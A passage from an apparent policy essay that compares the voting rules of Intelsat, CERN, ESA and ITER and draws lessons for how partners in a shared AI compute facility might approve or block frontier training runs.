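A quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid meeting, required the members present to have at least 8.5 more votes combined than the largest member had. The United States therefore couldn't pass whatever it wanted by meeting alone, but it could if Canada, Australia and Japan also attended, since the four together had exactly the 69.5 votes required.

The quorum also prevented the other eighteen members from meeting without the United States, because they had only 39 votes between them. An American boycott would have stopped all business, including any vote the Americans expected to lose. A drafter who removes a powerful partner's veto from the voting rule has to check that the partner can't still block decisions through the quorum.

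As manager, Comsat gave the Americans influence beyond their votes. It recommended the type of satellite, prepared the budgets and assessed contractors' bids. The committee had to approve only contracts worth more than $500,000. The equivalent in an AI facility would be a host state whose company writes the risk assessment and then casts the most votes on it.

### Buying the last 12.5 votes

Only the United States had a veto, so no ally could hold out for a payment by itself. The United States could also get the 12.5 votes it needed from different groups of allies, such as Britain and France, or Canada, Australia, Japan, Italy and Switzerland together. A member that asked for too much could expect the United States to seek votes from others.

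This is a good design for buying satellites, because the project can go ahead without concessions to every reluctant member. But when the vote is on a dangerous training run, a large partner can seek support from the allies who are least worried about the risk or who most need chip time. The rule guarantees that some other partner has agreed, but the run can be approved without the partner that has the best technical objections.

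### When the largest partner has a veto

It is tempting to read "the largest member plus 12.5" as a rule that always protects the largest member. In fact it depends on that member's size. Let *L* be the largest partner's votes out of 100. A proposal needs *L* + 12.5 votes, and everyone else together holds 100 − *L*. The others can therefore pass something against the largest partner's wishes whenever

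100 − *L* ≥ *L* + 12.5, or *L* ≤ 43.75.

The largest partner has a veto only if it holds more than 43.75% of the votes. With a margin of 8.5, the threshold is 45.75%. The American share could never fall below about 50.6% under the interim agreement, so the United States always had a veto. The drafters did not need to write one into the agreement.

Partner A in the nine-partner facility has 40 votes but no veto, because a proposal needs 52.5 votes and the other partners have 60 between them. To pass a proposal that A opposes, the others would have to be nearly unanimous, since A can block it with the help of C or of any two small partners. To block a proposal that A supports, B, C and D would need two small partners to join them. Under a plain two-thirds rule, A would have a veto.

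The formula does prevent the largest partner from approving anything alone, whatever its share. A two-thirds rule no longer does so once a partner holds two thirds of the votes.

The formula also has a defect that never arose at Intelsat. If the largest partner is small enough, the "special" majority is less than half of all votes. If the biggest of many partners held 30 votes, a run would need only 42.5 and could go ahead with 57.5 against it. In the nine-partner facility, the margin after sixty days would lower the requirement to 48.5. A and C, with 50 votes, could then approve a run, and the other seven partners, also with 50, could pass a resolution forbidding it. Anyone who copies the formula should also require more than half of all votes for every decision.

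### The permanent agreement of 1971

In COMSAT History's oral history *Abbott Washburn*, the American negotiator recalled that Intelsat had been "very much a creature of the United States" for six years. The talks on a permanent agreement were largely about changing that. Forethought writes that the Americans had expected to lose influence at this stage and had accepted this in exchange for controlling the early years.

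Under the US government's proposals of 1967 and 1969, votes would still depend on investment, but no member could cast more than 50% of them, and substantive decisions would need two thirds of the vote. This would have ended American control of ordinary business but kept the American veto for as long as the United States held more than a third of the votes.

The other members got better terms in the agreement that opened for signature in August 1971 and took effect in February 1973. The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) contains the original text, but governments later amended it, so newer versions have different rules. The original agreement replaced the old committee with a board of governors, designed to have about twenty members plus a few from regional groups.

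A governor's votes depended on the member's share of actual use, which also set its share of the investment. Only some kinds of use counted towards votes, mainly international public services and domestic links across oceans or great natural barriers. A member that used the satellites for other domestic traffic invested more but got no extra votes. A similar limit is worth adopting if a compute facility ties votes to use, since otherwise a partner could gain votes on future training runs by running more of them now.

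Article IX capped each governor at 40% of the votes and split any excess equally among the other governors. If the United States accounted for 52% of the use and there were twenty other governors, it would provide 52% of the investment but hold 40% of the votes, and each of the others would gain 0.6 percentage points. A governor with 2% would rise to 2.6%, and one with 10% to 10.6%, so small members gained the most in relative terms.

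A substantive decision could then pass in one of two ways:

- at least four governors voted for it, and together they held at least two thirds of the votes; or
- all the governors except at most three voted for it, however few votes they held.

With 40% of the votes, the United States could always prevent a two-thirds majority. But if it was the only opponent, the proposal still passed the second way, because every other governor supported it. To block a proposal, the United States needed three more governors to oppose it. Other members could also block a proposal if at least four of them opposed it and together held more than a third of the votes.

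The first route required four governors to prevent the United States and two large users with 27% of the vote between them from deciding everything. A quorum could be reached by the same two routes as a vote, so the United States could no longer block decisions by staying away either.

The Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements* describes the rule at Inmarsat, the organisation for maritime satellites, where a substantive decision needed both a majority of members and two thirds of the weighted votes. When a rule joins two tests with "and" like this, opponents who can defeat either one have a veto. Intelsat joined its tests with "or", so opponents had to defeat both.

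### The 1971 rule with nine partners

Intelsat's "all but three" rule was demanding on a board of twenty, where it required seventeen governors. On a council of nine it requires only six. C, E, F, G, H and I could approve a run with 30 of the 100 votes, over the objections of the three partners who pay for 70% of the machines. The closest equivalent for nine partners is "all but one". The table compares these rules, leaving out deadlines.

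| Rule | Can A block alone? | Smallest group that can block without A | Fewest votes that can approve a run against A's wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of votes | Yes | B, C and one small partner | Impossible |
| Largest partner plus 12.5 | No | B, C, D and two small partners | 56 |
| 1971 rule, all but three | No | B, C and two small partners | 30 |
| 1971 rule, all but one | No | B, C and one small partner | 60 |

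"All but one" looks like the best of the four for a facility that wants to avoid both a lone veto and an easily assembled majority. A can still stop a run if it persuades any other partner, even E, that the run is dangerous. If it can't, its objection probably has more to do with politics than with risk. But A may have intelligence that it can't share, or the only experts able to spot the problem, in which case the other eight would overrule the one partner who was right.

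Even then, a vote by eight partners to start a run may have little effect if the host objects. Intelsat never had this problem, because its satellites were in orbit rather than on a member's territory.

### Other bodies with equal votes

The 1971 agreement also created two bodies in which every member had one vote and substantive decisions needed two thirds of those present and voting. In one of them, the Meeting of Signatories, the members' telecommunications operators set general rules on earth stations, capacity allotment and charges. The board of governors had to recommend these rules first, so the big users kept some control over them. Forethought describes the Meeting as having weighted votes, but Article VIII of the treaty gives each signatory one vote.

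The governments in the Assembly of Parties had to authorise specialised uses of the satellites, such as navigation or broadcasting directly to the public. They had to do so at the planning stage, either by general rules or case by case. The treaty excluded military purposes from these uses. An AI facility could divide its decisions in a similar way, with weighted votes on budgets and chip purchases and equal votes on new kinds of workload, since a state with 4% of the investment has as much to lose from a dangerous model as one with 40%.

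Under the 1971 rules, procedural questions needed only a simple majority of the governors present and voting, with one vote each. The chairman decided whether a question was procedural, and it took two thirds of the governors to overrule him. In a compute facility, a chairman with this power could send a training run to the easier vote by calling it a scheduling matter.

### How often the members voted

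Forethought reports that the interim committee made most of its decisions unanimously. It doesn't say how many votes took place or how often one side gave way because it knew it would lose. This evidence therefore doesn't show whether the margin of 12.5 restrained the Americans. They may have dropped proposals that the Europeans disliked, or there may have been few serious disagreements. Blake and Payton's point that members bargain with the formal rule in mind fits the first explanation, but members had less to bargain over if they all wanted the satellites to work.

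Weighted voting didn't paralyse Intelsat, which launched its first satellite in April 1965 and had global coverage by 1969. This is decent evidence that a project with one dominant member can build something quickly under such rules, but much weaker evidence about whether the other members can stop something. Intelsat's members voted on what to buy, what to charge and whom to admit, and a bad decision would have cost them money. They never had to decide whether to refuse a project that might endanger everyone but that the largest member badly wanted.

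### "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's plan for an AI project borrows Intelsat's weighted votes and higher bar for major decisions, but with different numbers. The United States gets 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders share 15%. Another 10% goes to all countries "in good standing", meaning those that agree not to train frontier models themselves. Non-founding members can buy the remaining 23% in stages. Votes are allocated by equity, except that companies and individuals who buy shares get no votes.

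Since training approval isn't on the list of major decisions, the United States could approve a run alone, whether inside or outside the facility. However, AI development has to follow a "responsible scaling policy", a set of rules on what safeguards must be in place before models get more capable, and the policy needs a two-thirds majority. A detailed policy could constrain the United States, but if it alone decides whether each run complies, its partners are in the same position as Intelsat's members, who shared control of the standards for earth stations but not of the decisions on each station.

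Forethought intends the United States to win most votes. It argues that this makes the project more feasible and quicker to act, and that the likely alternative is American dominance without partners. This is a reasonable argument for letting the United States decide ordinary business. It is weaker for training runs, since partners would join in large part to be able to refuse them. Under the plan, the partners' remaining protection against a run they oppose would be the kill switches in the data centres.

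The two-thirds majority for major decisions also has a weakness, because shares owned by companies carry no votes. If states buy all of the 23% that's for sale, there are 100 votes, and a major decision needs 66.7. The United States and the eight other founders would have 67 together, so the United States would need either every founder or some of the other voters. If companies buy the whole 23%, there are only 77 votes, and the United States has 52 of them, or 67.5%. It could then choose the AI company, release a model's weights and amend the treaty without any other member's support.

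The American share of the votes would reach two thirds once companies held 22 of the 23 points. The same thing would happen before anyone had bought anything, because the 23% goes on sale in stages and unsold shares have no owner to vote them. There would again be 77 votes on the first day, when the project would choose its AI developer.

The United States' share of the votes could be even larger than this. Seats on the project's board go to countries with more than 1% of the investment, but countries in good standing receive their equity without investing, so they may not get seats. If nobody casts their 10 votes, the United States starts with 52 of 67, or 77.6%. Companies would then have to buy only 12 points of equity for it to keep two thirds permanently.

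In the plan's summary, a major decision also needs the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. With nine founders, the United States would need five others, and any four could block a decision. This would close the loophole. However, the draft treaty at the end of the plan omits this requirement, and its governance section mentions only the two-thirds vote share.

A drafter could fix the problem in the voting rule itself. The rule could require two thirds of all equity, including non-voting shares, so that selling shares to companies never makes a major decision easier to pass. Or it could return to the 1964 formula, under which the United States would always need some votes from others. That formula's fixed margin would need some care, because if only the founders voted, the Americans would need 12.5 of the other founders' 15 votes, and two or three small states could block any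 major decision.

It would be safer to state the margin as a proportion of the other members' votes. In 1964, 12.5 votes were 32% of those votes. If a major decision had required the largest member's votes plus a third of everyone else's, the United States would have needed 8.3 votes from others when there were 77 votes in total, and 16 when there were 100. For the nine-partner facility, this rule would require 60 votes. A's eight partners hold exactly 60 together, so A still could not veto a decision that all of them supported.

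Forethought's draft is also an interim arrangement, like the one in 1964. Members would have to make a permanent one within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that comes first. Intelsat's other members got better terms in the permanent agreement, but by then the Americans had already chosen the satellite, the decision they cared about most. In an AI project, the most important decisions may all come before the renegotiation, so a partner that lets the United States approve training runs alone during the interim may have little left to bargain over.

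## Giving each state one vote: CERN and ESA

Partners who can't agree on how to weight votes can give each state one vote, as CERN and the European Space Agency (ESA) do. In both organisations, richer states pay far more than poorer ones.

### Four kinds of majority

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) gives each member state one vote in the Council. The majority needed for a decision depends on its subject.

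| Majority | Examples of decisions |
|---|---|
| More than half of the states voting | Scientific policy, staff numbers, anything the treaty doesn't list elsewhere |
| Two thirds of the states voting | The budget for each programme |
| Two thirds of all members | A new programme, a change to a programme's definition, the scale of contributions, hiring or dismissing a Director-General, cooperation with outside bodies, expelling a member |
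| Every member | Admitting a new state, amending the convention |

When the rule counts all members, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. With 23 members, a two-thirds majority requires 16 votes, so eight states can defeat a proposal by abstaining. When the rule counts only the states voting, an abstention makes the proposal easier to pass.

Members choose which programmes to join but must join at least one of the basic ones. On matters within a programme, a state can vote only if it takes part or if the matter directly affects another programme that it has joined. This limit doesn't apply to decisions that need unanimity or two thirds of all members. If a decision needs two thirds of all members and directly concerns a programme, it must also win two thirds of the states taking part in that programme.

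### Why equal votes were controversial

The Council bases contributions on each member's national income, averaged over three years. A state with ten times the income of another therefore pays about ten times as much, but each has one vote. Forethought reports that outside observers pushed for weighted voting at CERN and that equal votes were controversial. It doesn't record their arguments, but an obvious objection is that the members that paid least could outvote those that paid most on how to spend the money.

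The founders protected the largest contributors in other ways. The convention could take effect only after seven states had ratified it, including Switzerland, the host, and together accounting for at least 75% of the contributions. The Council can cap any member's share of a programme's cost. In the original text, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1960), a state had no vote on a supplementary programme it didn't pay for, unless it had paid for the facilities involved.

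### The votes on Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, CERN's Council had to decide what to do about its ties with Russia, and its members disagreed. Russia was an observer without a vote, and about a thousand Russian and Belarusian scientists were working with the laboratory. On 8 March the Council suspended Russia's observer status and ruled out new collaborations with the country, according to CERN's *Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022). On 25 March it took similar steps against the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR), an intergovernmental laboratory near Moscow funded mostly by the Russian government.

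Ending the existing cooperation took much longer. In June 2022 the Council declared that it intended to end the agreements with Russia and Belarus when they expired in 2024. It made the binding decision on 15 December 2023 in a secret ballot that required a two-thirds majority. The Geneva Observer's *The Inside Story of How CERN Sanctioned Russia* (2024), citing anonymous sources, reported that 17 of the 23 members voted to end cooperation, while Hungary, Israel, Italy, Serbia, Slovakia and Switzerland abstained. If the rule required two thirds of all members, two more abstentions would have defeated the proposal. Cooperation with Russian institutes ended on 30 November 2024, as Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) reported.

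The Council twice failed to end its agreement with JINR. Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024), citing the news outlet T-invariant, reports that 13 of the 23 members voted for termination on 20 June 2024, three short of two thirds. A vote in March had also fallen short, and Germany's abstention was decisive. According to Swissinfo, many states abstained in June and Hungary opposed termination. The official record, CERN's *Two-Hundred-and-Seventeenth Session of the Council* (2024), gives no vote count, only the decision not to terminate.

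If T-invariant's count is right, most members wanted to end the agreement, and it survived because the Council voted on whether to end it rather than whether to continue it. The agreement renews for five years unless one side gives notice six months ahead, and giving notice needed two thirds. The convention also requires two thirds of all members to approve starting cooperation with an outside body. By T-invariant's count, a vote on continuing would have had at most ten members in favour, and the agreement would have ended. A compute council would have the same problem with any permission that renews automatically, such as a standing approval for jobs that follow a large training run.

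These votes are decent evidence that a council that gives each state one vote can act without unanimous support. Temporary measures took two weeks and the final decision almost 22 months. Those delays are tolerable for a scientific agreement, but even two weeks is a long time to wait if testers find that a model has become dangerous partway through training.

The states that didn't support the decision also had fairly little at stake, while a state outvoted on a training run could lose much more. CERN's management warned the members that 55 of the affected scientists were critical to running the Large Hadron Collider. Russia had been paying about 4.5% of the yearly running costs of the collider's experiments, or 2.3 million Swiss francs, and had promised 40 million francs for an upgrade, according to Dawn's *500 scientists to be impacted if Europe lab cuts Russia ties*.

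The 17 states also probably did not reach separate judgments. A Geneva ambassador told The Geneva Observer that the real discussions took place in governments and ministries. John Ellis, a physicist who worked at CERN for 38 years, thought Britain's political line came from the top of the government and went against what most scientists would have been comfortable with. Equal votes can therefore make agreement among allies look like independent assessments of a risk.

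### What ESA's members may decline

ESA also gives each member one vote, but members can opt out of some of its work. The *Convention for the establishment of a European Space Agency* (1975), as printed by the United Nations, separates mandatory activities from optional programmes. Every member takes part in the mandatory activities, which include basic research and a scientific programme with its own satellites. Members pay for these according to national income, but no member has to pay more than 25% of the total.

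According to a paper of the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, ESA's predecessor first made a clear legal distinction between the two kinds of activity in December 1971. The French Senate explained that the treaty didn't oblige every state to join all of the new agency's work because that work would be so broad, from research satellites to launchers.

Members must agree unanimously on the level of resources for the mandatory activities in each five-year period, so the smallest member can block the total. Towards the end of the third year, they set the level for a new five-year period that starts when that year ends. If they can't agree, the old level still has two years to run.

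This works less well for compute. If the computing behind frontier models keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest training run will be 25 times bigger after two years, and a budget set for the old machines won't pay for it. A partner that wanted the facility to fall behind could refuse to approve a new budget.

Optional programmes need the approval of a majority of all members. A member that doesn't want to take part must formally declare this within three months. After that, it can't vote on matters "concerning exclusively" the programme, and the Council doesn't count it when calculating the majority for those votes. The participants approve the programme's budget by a two-thirds majority.

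Under the annexes to ESA's *Convention for the establishment of a European Space Agency* (2005), starting a new phase of an optional programme, or ending the programme, takes two thirds of the participants, who must also pay at least two thirds of the contributions. ESA therefore adds a weighted test to its equal votes for some of the most important decisions about money. No state has to pay more than 25% under the normal scale of contributions, so a state gets a veto under the weighted test only if it takes on more than a third of the cost.

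If the participants fail to approve a new phase, those who want to continue may make their own arrangements and report them to the Council, which takes any necessary measures. A participant may also leave if costs run more than 20% over the agreed amount. These rules let a satellite project continue when some of its backers lose interest. In a compute facility, they could let a few partners continue a training run that the group had just failed to approve, so a drafter who borrows ESA's phases should leave out the right to continue without the others.

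### Geographic return

ESA's members get much of their money back as contracts for their own companies. This policy, called geographic return, uses a return coefficient, which is a state's share of the value of all contracts divided by its share of all contributions. A state that pays 4% of the costs and wins 3% of the contracts has a coefficient of 0.75. Contracts of greater technological interest count more.

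The ideal coefficient is 1. Formal reviews take place every five years, and the Council sets a minimum that can never be lower than 0.8. If a state seems likely to fall below the minimum, correcting this takes precedence over ESA's usual rules for awarding contracts. These rules are from the 2005 edition, and ESA amended the annexes again in 2009.

Geographic return is a permanent form of the side payments that Posner and Sykes consider hard to arrange. ESA's formula settles much of the bargaining in advance, so a member doesn't need to hold up a particular satellite to get work for its factories. The drawback is that a contract may go to a company that isn't the best or cheapest. It is hard to know how many votes the formula has changed, because a state that expects its share has no reason to reveal that it would otherwise have refused.

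An AI facility would struggle to copy this because only a few suppliers make the chips. In the nine-partner facility, A pays 40% of the costs and the other eight pay 60%. To give each of the eight a coefficient of at least 0.8, the facility must award them at least 48% of its contracts. That is impossible if A's companies make the chips and chips take more than 52% of spending. The partners could count chip time as part of the return, since the facility can divide that time in any proportion.

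A partner whose companies earn money only when the facility builds and trains also has a reason to approve the next run. This incentive matters more when the vote is on a dangerous run than when it is on a satellite. It would be safer if a state's contracts and chip time did not depend on whether it accepted or refused a particular run.

### Would the largest partner join?

With one vote each and a two-thirds threshold, any four of the nine partners can block a run, even the four smallest. A, B and C pay 70% of the costs but need a fourth partner to block anything.

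The result also depends on how the rule treats abstentions. Suppose the nine partners use CERN's quorum rule, which requires five of them to be present if all nine may vote. The table gives the votes needed to approve a run.

| Rule | All nine vote | Three abstain | Only five attend, and all vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half of those voting | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Two thirds of those voting | 6 | 4 | 4 |
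| Two thirds of all partners | 6 | 6 | Can't pass |

Under the first rule, three states paying 12% of the costs could approve a frontier run at a poorly attended meeting. A drafter should therefore count all partners in votes on starting a dangerous workload. Counting all partners also makes it harder to stop something, as the JINR votes showed.

A would pay 40% of the costs for one ninth of the votes, and it would lose the veto it has under a weighted two-thirds rule. Some evidence suggests that powerful states refuse such terms. Forethought writes that the United States wanted weighted voting in the International Seabed Authority and stayed out when it didn't get it. The International Trade Organization, planned in the 1940s, never got started because its votes weren't weighted in favour of Western powers. Those powers did join the GATT trade agreement despite its equal votes, but GATT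 was mostly a forum for negotiation and easy to leave.

Large states accepted equal votes in CERN and ESA, but neither organization asked any member to give up a technology that might decide its military position. A would have to accept limits on its own training as well as an equal vote, and it might be able to build the machines alone. It seems unlikely to agree if six smaller partners could approve a run it considers dangerous, or if four could refuse one it considers essential.

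One concession would be to lower A's bill. Under ESA's 25% cap, the other eight partners would pay 75% instead of 60%, so each of their shares would rise by a quarter. B would pay 25%, the most the cap allows, C and D would pay 12.5% each, and the five small partners would pay 5% each. But for the $1 trillion run that Forethought expects, B would owe another $50 billion and each small partner another $10 billion.

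Alternatively, A could ask for ESA's double test, which requires approval from two thirds of the partners and from partners making two thirds of the contributions. This would restore A's veto and also let any four partners block a proposal. A might agree to that rule, and it would protect A's partners well against a dangerous run, but it would also make the facility easy to paralyse.

A might also accept plain equal votes because it expects to ignore the results. As the host, it controls the building and the power supply. ESA's treaty makes a departing state compensate the agency for property lost on its territory, but a state that had just taken control of a frontier model could probably afford the compensation.

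### Opting out of a shared danger

ESA's optional programmes deal well with disagreements over money. If E doesn't want to pay for a new rocket, it can stay out, and the others don't have to buy its consent. E is hardly worse off than if the project didn't exist. The partners in an AI facility could use the same system to pay for extra buildings, or for running a finished, approved model for some partners' users.

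ESA's rule that states have no vote on optional programmes they don't join depends on those states being safe from the consequences. A state that declines to join a training run doesn't pay for the chips, but it is still exposed if the model helps somebody make a biological weapon or escapes its operators' control. Applied to training runs, the rule would take votes away from the states that thought a run too dangerous to join.

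Suppose A, B, C, D and E want a run, but F, G, H and I think it is reckless. Under a two-thirds rule that counts all partners, those four can block it. Under the ESA system, five of the nine votes are enough to accept the run as an optional programme, and the four opponents then opt out. If the other five pay in proportion to their usual shares, A, B, C and D can approve each new phase, because they are four of the five participants and pay about 95% of the cost. F, G, H and I have no say, even if tests in the third month show that they were right.

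States that object to a run could stay in to keep their votes, but then they would have to help pay for it, which is perverse. ESA requires each participant to contribute at least a quarter of its usual percentage unless all the participants agree otherwise. For a hypothetical $10 billion run, a partner with a usual share of 4% would pay $400 million on the normal scale and at least $100 million under this rule.

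In a hypothetical example, a run is worth 150 units after costs to its five participants, or 30 each. It has a 2% chance of causing an accident in which each of the nine partners would lose 1,000 units, an expected loss of 20 each. Each participant therefore expects to gain 10 units and votes yes, while each of the four non-participants expects to lose 20. The group as a whole expects to lose 30 units, even though each participant voted in its own interest.

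One reply is that the participants could compensate the others. If they had to pay the expected loss in advance, they would owe 80 units, more than the 50 they expect to gain, and they would drop the run. This gives the right answer only if everyone accepts the 2% estimate. At 1%, the participants would expect to gain 100 units and owe 40, and the run would go ahead. They would therefore have reason to argue for the lower estimate, so the technical panel would have to set it. A promise to pay after an accident is worth less, because the four would be claiming 4,000 units from states that had just suffered the same disaster.

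An objecting state could also argue from the wording of the ESA treaty, which removes its vote only on matters that exclusively concern a programme it hasn't joined. A run that endangers everyone arguably isn't such a matter. But the participants would deny this, and ESA sends unresolved disputes over its treaty to arbitration, which could easily take longer than the run. CERN's wording is worse for the objector, because a state outside a programme can vote only if the matter directly affects another programme that the state has joined, so a danger to its population isn't enough.

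CERN's rule for its largest decisions is more useful. New programmes and changes to their definition need the votes of two thirds of all members, including those who won't take part, and of two thirds of the participants. In the example, a run would need six of the nine partners and four of the five participants. The other four, F, G, H and I, could together block it without paying anything.

A drafter could therefore let partners opt out of paying for a run but not out of voting on its safety. Only the partners paying for the run would decide on its budget, contractors and schedule. All nine partners would vote on whether the run may start, whether it may grow beyond its approved size, and whether it must stop.

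A state that has put no money into a run loses nothing by delaying it. Four such states could together withhold approval to get chip time or a favour unrelated to the facility. The rules could require them to give a technical reason that the panel must answer, which would expose some bad-faith refusals. But a state that sincerely distrusted the panel could still vote no, and it should be able to, because the run could harm it even if it hadn't paid for it.

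## Requiring every partner's consent: ITER

The strictest way to protect partners from a dangerous run is to give each of them a veto over it. Rivals have handled such vetoes at ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that seven partners are building in the south of France. The partners are China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States and Euratom, the atomic energy community through which the European Union takes part. Euratom hosts the project and pays the most.

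### Which decisions need all seven

ITER's founding treaty, the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), as printed in the Official Journal of the European Union, requires the consent of all seven members for only some Council decisions. For the others, members must try to reach consensus and take a weighted vote if they fail.

| Subject | All seven must agree | Weighted vote if consensus fails |
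|---|---|---|
| Money | Total budget for each phase, how members share the costs, loans | Annual budget, annual accounts |
| People | The Director-General, the main management structure, the number of staff | Other senior staff |
| Work | The initial project plan | Annual programme, updates to the plan, technical documents |
| Membership and rules | New members, cooperation with outside bodies, voting weights, proposals to amend the treaty | Rules on intellectual property |

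ITER's closest equivalent to approving a training run is approving the annual programme of work, which takes only a weighted vote. Each member can veto decisions on money, senior appointments, membership and the treaty itself. A shared compute facility that copied these rules would give every partner a veto over its total budget but not over individual training runs.

The last item on the unanimity list covers waivers of legal immunity and any "other powers" the Council may need. On a plain reading, a question that nobody foresaw in 2006 therefore needs all seven votes. At CERN, such questions need only a simple majority. An AI facility would face new kinds of workload every year, so the rule for unforeseen questions would affect it more than it affects a reactor.

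The treaty leaves the vote weights to the Council's rules of procedure. Forethought's overview gives Europe 45% of the votes and each other member 10%, but those figures look like shares of the construction costs. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006) describes draft rules that give Europe a third of the votes during construction. The Council may have changed the numbers when it adopted the rules.

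| | Construction | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| Euratom's share of costs | 45.5% | 34% |
| Euratom's votes | 3 of 9 | 6 of 20 |
| Other members' votes | 1 each | Japan and the US 3 each; China, India, Russia and South Korea 2 each |
| Needed to pass | 6 votes | 11 votes from at least four members |
| Who can block | Euratom and any other member, or any four others | Euratom and any two other members, or any four others |

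Euratom can't block a weighted vote alone in either phase. During construction, it pays for almost half the machine, but the other six members have exactly the six votes needed to overrule it. The Commission explains that the members wanted votes to reflect contributions without letting one member dominate.

The host has a stronger position on safety. Any decision about public health, nuclear safety, licensing or environmental protection needs Euratom's agreement, and ITER must obey French law in these areas. In early 2022, France's nuclear regulator held up the welding of the reactor's vacuum vessel until ITER had answered questions about radiation shielding, and no Council vote was needed. An AI facility's host would probably want a similar right to refuse dangerous work on its soil, and it would have a good case. But a reactor accident would mostly harm the people nearby, while a dangerous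 model could harm every partner, so the others could reasonably ask for the same right.

### The resets of 2016 and 2024

ITER is very late, though the vetoes may not be the cause. In June 2016 the Council moved the first test of the machine from 2020 to December 2025, as Nuclear Engineering International reported, and the members then had to approve the schedule themselves. The project did not meet that date either. According to the ITER Organization's *Summary of Presentation by Pietro Barabaschi, ITER Director-General* (2024), research will now start in 2034, with a more complete machine, and the main experiments, which use deuterium and tritium as fuel, will start in 2039 instead of 2035. *ITER's new project baseline*, from the Polish fusion institute IFPiLM, put the extra cost at €5 billion, a figure still under review.

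Barabaschi blamed the pandemic, faulty components that needed repairs, and over-optimistic planning. He didn't mention the voting rule, but a director-general has little reason to criticise the states that employ him.

The Council took months to review the 2024 plan but didn't stop the work. It received the proposal in June and asked for more analysis. In November, according to the ITER Organization's *35th ITER Council Meeting* (2024), it endorsed the "overall approach", asked for savings, and approved a 2025 budget that followed the new plan. Staff had been working to the proposed schedule all year. By the ITER Organization's *38th ITER Council Meeting* (2026), the Council was treating the plan as in force.

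Separating the total budget from the annual budgets probably helped. A member that withheld its consent to a new total couldn't have shut down the site quickly, because the following year's money needed only a weighted vote. An AI facility could copy this by requiring unanimity for a five-year budget and a weighted vote for each year's spending within it.

Unanimity didn't prevent reform. An official assessment in 2013 called ITER's decision-making "ill-defined and poorly implemented". The ITER Organization's *ITER Council approves actions to improve project management* (2014) reports that the Council unanimously adopted reforms in response to all of its recommendations.

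ITER's members could also hold up the project by delivering their parts late. More than 80% of the construction resources come as components, which each member orders from its own companies through its own agency. Soon after becoming director-general in 2015, Bernard Bigot complained in *Nuclear physics pull together for fusion* that nobody had clear authority over the whole project. The deputy directors-general both ran departments and represented their governments. When something went wrong, the members argued over who should pay, and redesigning the vacuum vessel alone had already cost tens of millions of euros. Bigot took the job on condition that he got full authority, and he asked for a reserve fund to settle such problems without waiting for the members.

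A compute facility in which one partner supplies the chips, another the power equipment and a third the cooling would have the same weakness, because each supplier could delay a run that the council had approved. Partners who pay in cash have much less power to cause such delays.

### Russia after 2022

Russia's membership shows a drawback of requiring unanimity when relations between partners break down. After the invasion of Ukraine, CERN's members ended their cooperation with Russia, which was only an observer there, by a two-thirds vote. Russia is a full member of ITER, and the treaty has no clause for expelling a member, according to a White House spokesperson cited in Ambrose's report on American research ties for the American Physical Society. The other members could try to add one, but an amendment needs the Council's unanimous recommendation and then ratification by every party,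 so Russia would have to agree.

The Council didn't try. Science|Business, a news outlet that covers research policy, reported in 2022 that the Council had met without discussing Ukraine and that Russia's role was unchanged. Russia has continued to supply parts, including superconducting magnets. Sanctions slowed some deliveries, according to Science|Business's report on a European audit. Russia's science minister visited the site in July 2026 and called ITER "a unique space of trust", according to the ITER Organization (2026).

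European Pravda's *Why Russia still cooperates with Europeans in the nuclear sector* (2026) calls Russia's continued participation in ITER alarming, and argues that the project has become an exception to the sanctions and that Russia's role as a supplier has grown. But the unanimity rule did what its signatories wanted, since no majority could take the project away from a member that had paid for part of it. Which view is right for AI depends on what an excluded state would do next, since a partner expelled from a compute facility might resume frontier training at home.

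Russia also has a say over other countries' access. Science|Business' *UK mulls associate membership of ITER fusion project after ditching full participation* noted that every member, Russia included, would have to approve Britain's association with the project. No public evidence shows that Russia has used this power to extract concessions.

The ITER members' most valuable veto will be over extending the treaty. The treaty runs from October 2007 to October 2042, and it reserves the last five years, from October 2037, for shutting the reactor down unless France accepts a shorter period. The main experiments aren't due until 2039. The members can extend the treaty by up to ten years, but they must decide unanimously by October 2036, six years before it expires. Any one of the seven could therefore put the project's main purpose at risk by refusing to sign. A compute treaty with a fixed term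 and unanimous renewal would create the same opportunity, probably much sooner, because governments are unlikely to accept frontier AI rules for 35 years.

### What Japan received for the site

The need for every partner's consent delayed ITER even before its treaty existed. By December 2003 the negotiators were deadlocked over whether to build at Cadarache in France or Rokkasho in Japan. China and Russia favoured the French site, and the United States and South Korea favoured the Japanese one. The deadlock lasted until June 2005, when Japan accepted Cadarache.

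Under the terms listed by the European Commission, Euratom and Japan would each put €339 million into joint fusion research in Japan. Euratom would support a Japanese candidate for director-general and accept more Japanese staff than Japan's 10% contribution would justify. As part of its own contribution, Euratom would also buy components worth about 10% of the construction costs from Japanese suppliers. Together with the parts Japan itself contributes, this would give Japanese industry roughly twice the work that Japan's share would justify.

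This is a fairly benign example. Japan had a serious site of its own and made a real concession, and most of the payment was for fusion research. The partners were deciding who got what, and nobody thought either site was too dangerous to build on. Even so, a single question delayed agreement for 18 months.

### How a holdout sets its price

Suppose a run is worth 90 units in total to eight of the nine partners in the invented facility, and makes no difference to E. Under unanimity, E can refuse until the others pay it. If E can make a final offer that they believe, it can ask for 89, because they are still better off with 1 unit than with nothing. If two partners each hold out for 50, their combined demand of 100 exceeds the value of the run to everyone else, and the run fails even though some deal would have suited all nine.

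If any six of the nine partners can approve a run, partners have to compete to sell their votes. Suppose a run is worth 90 units to A and the other eight are indifferent. A needs five of their votes. If E asks for 10 units, A can go to F, who may accept 9, and then to G. Three of the eight will end up with nothing, so each has a reason to undercut the others, and the price of a vote falls close to zero.

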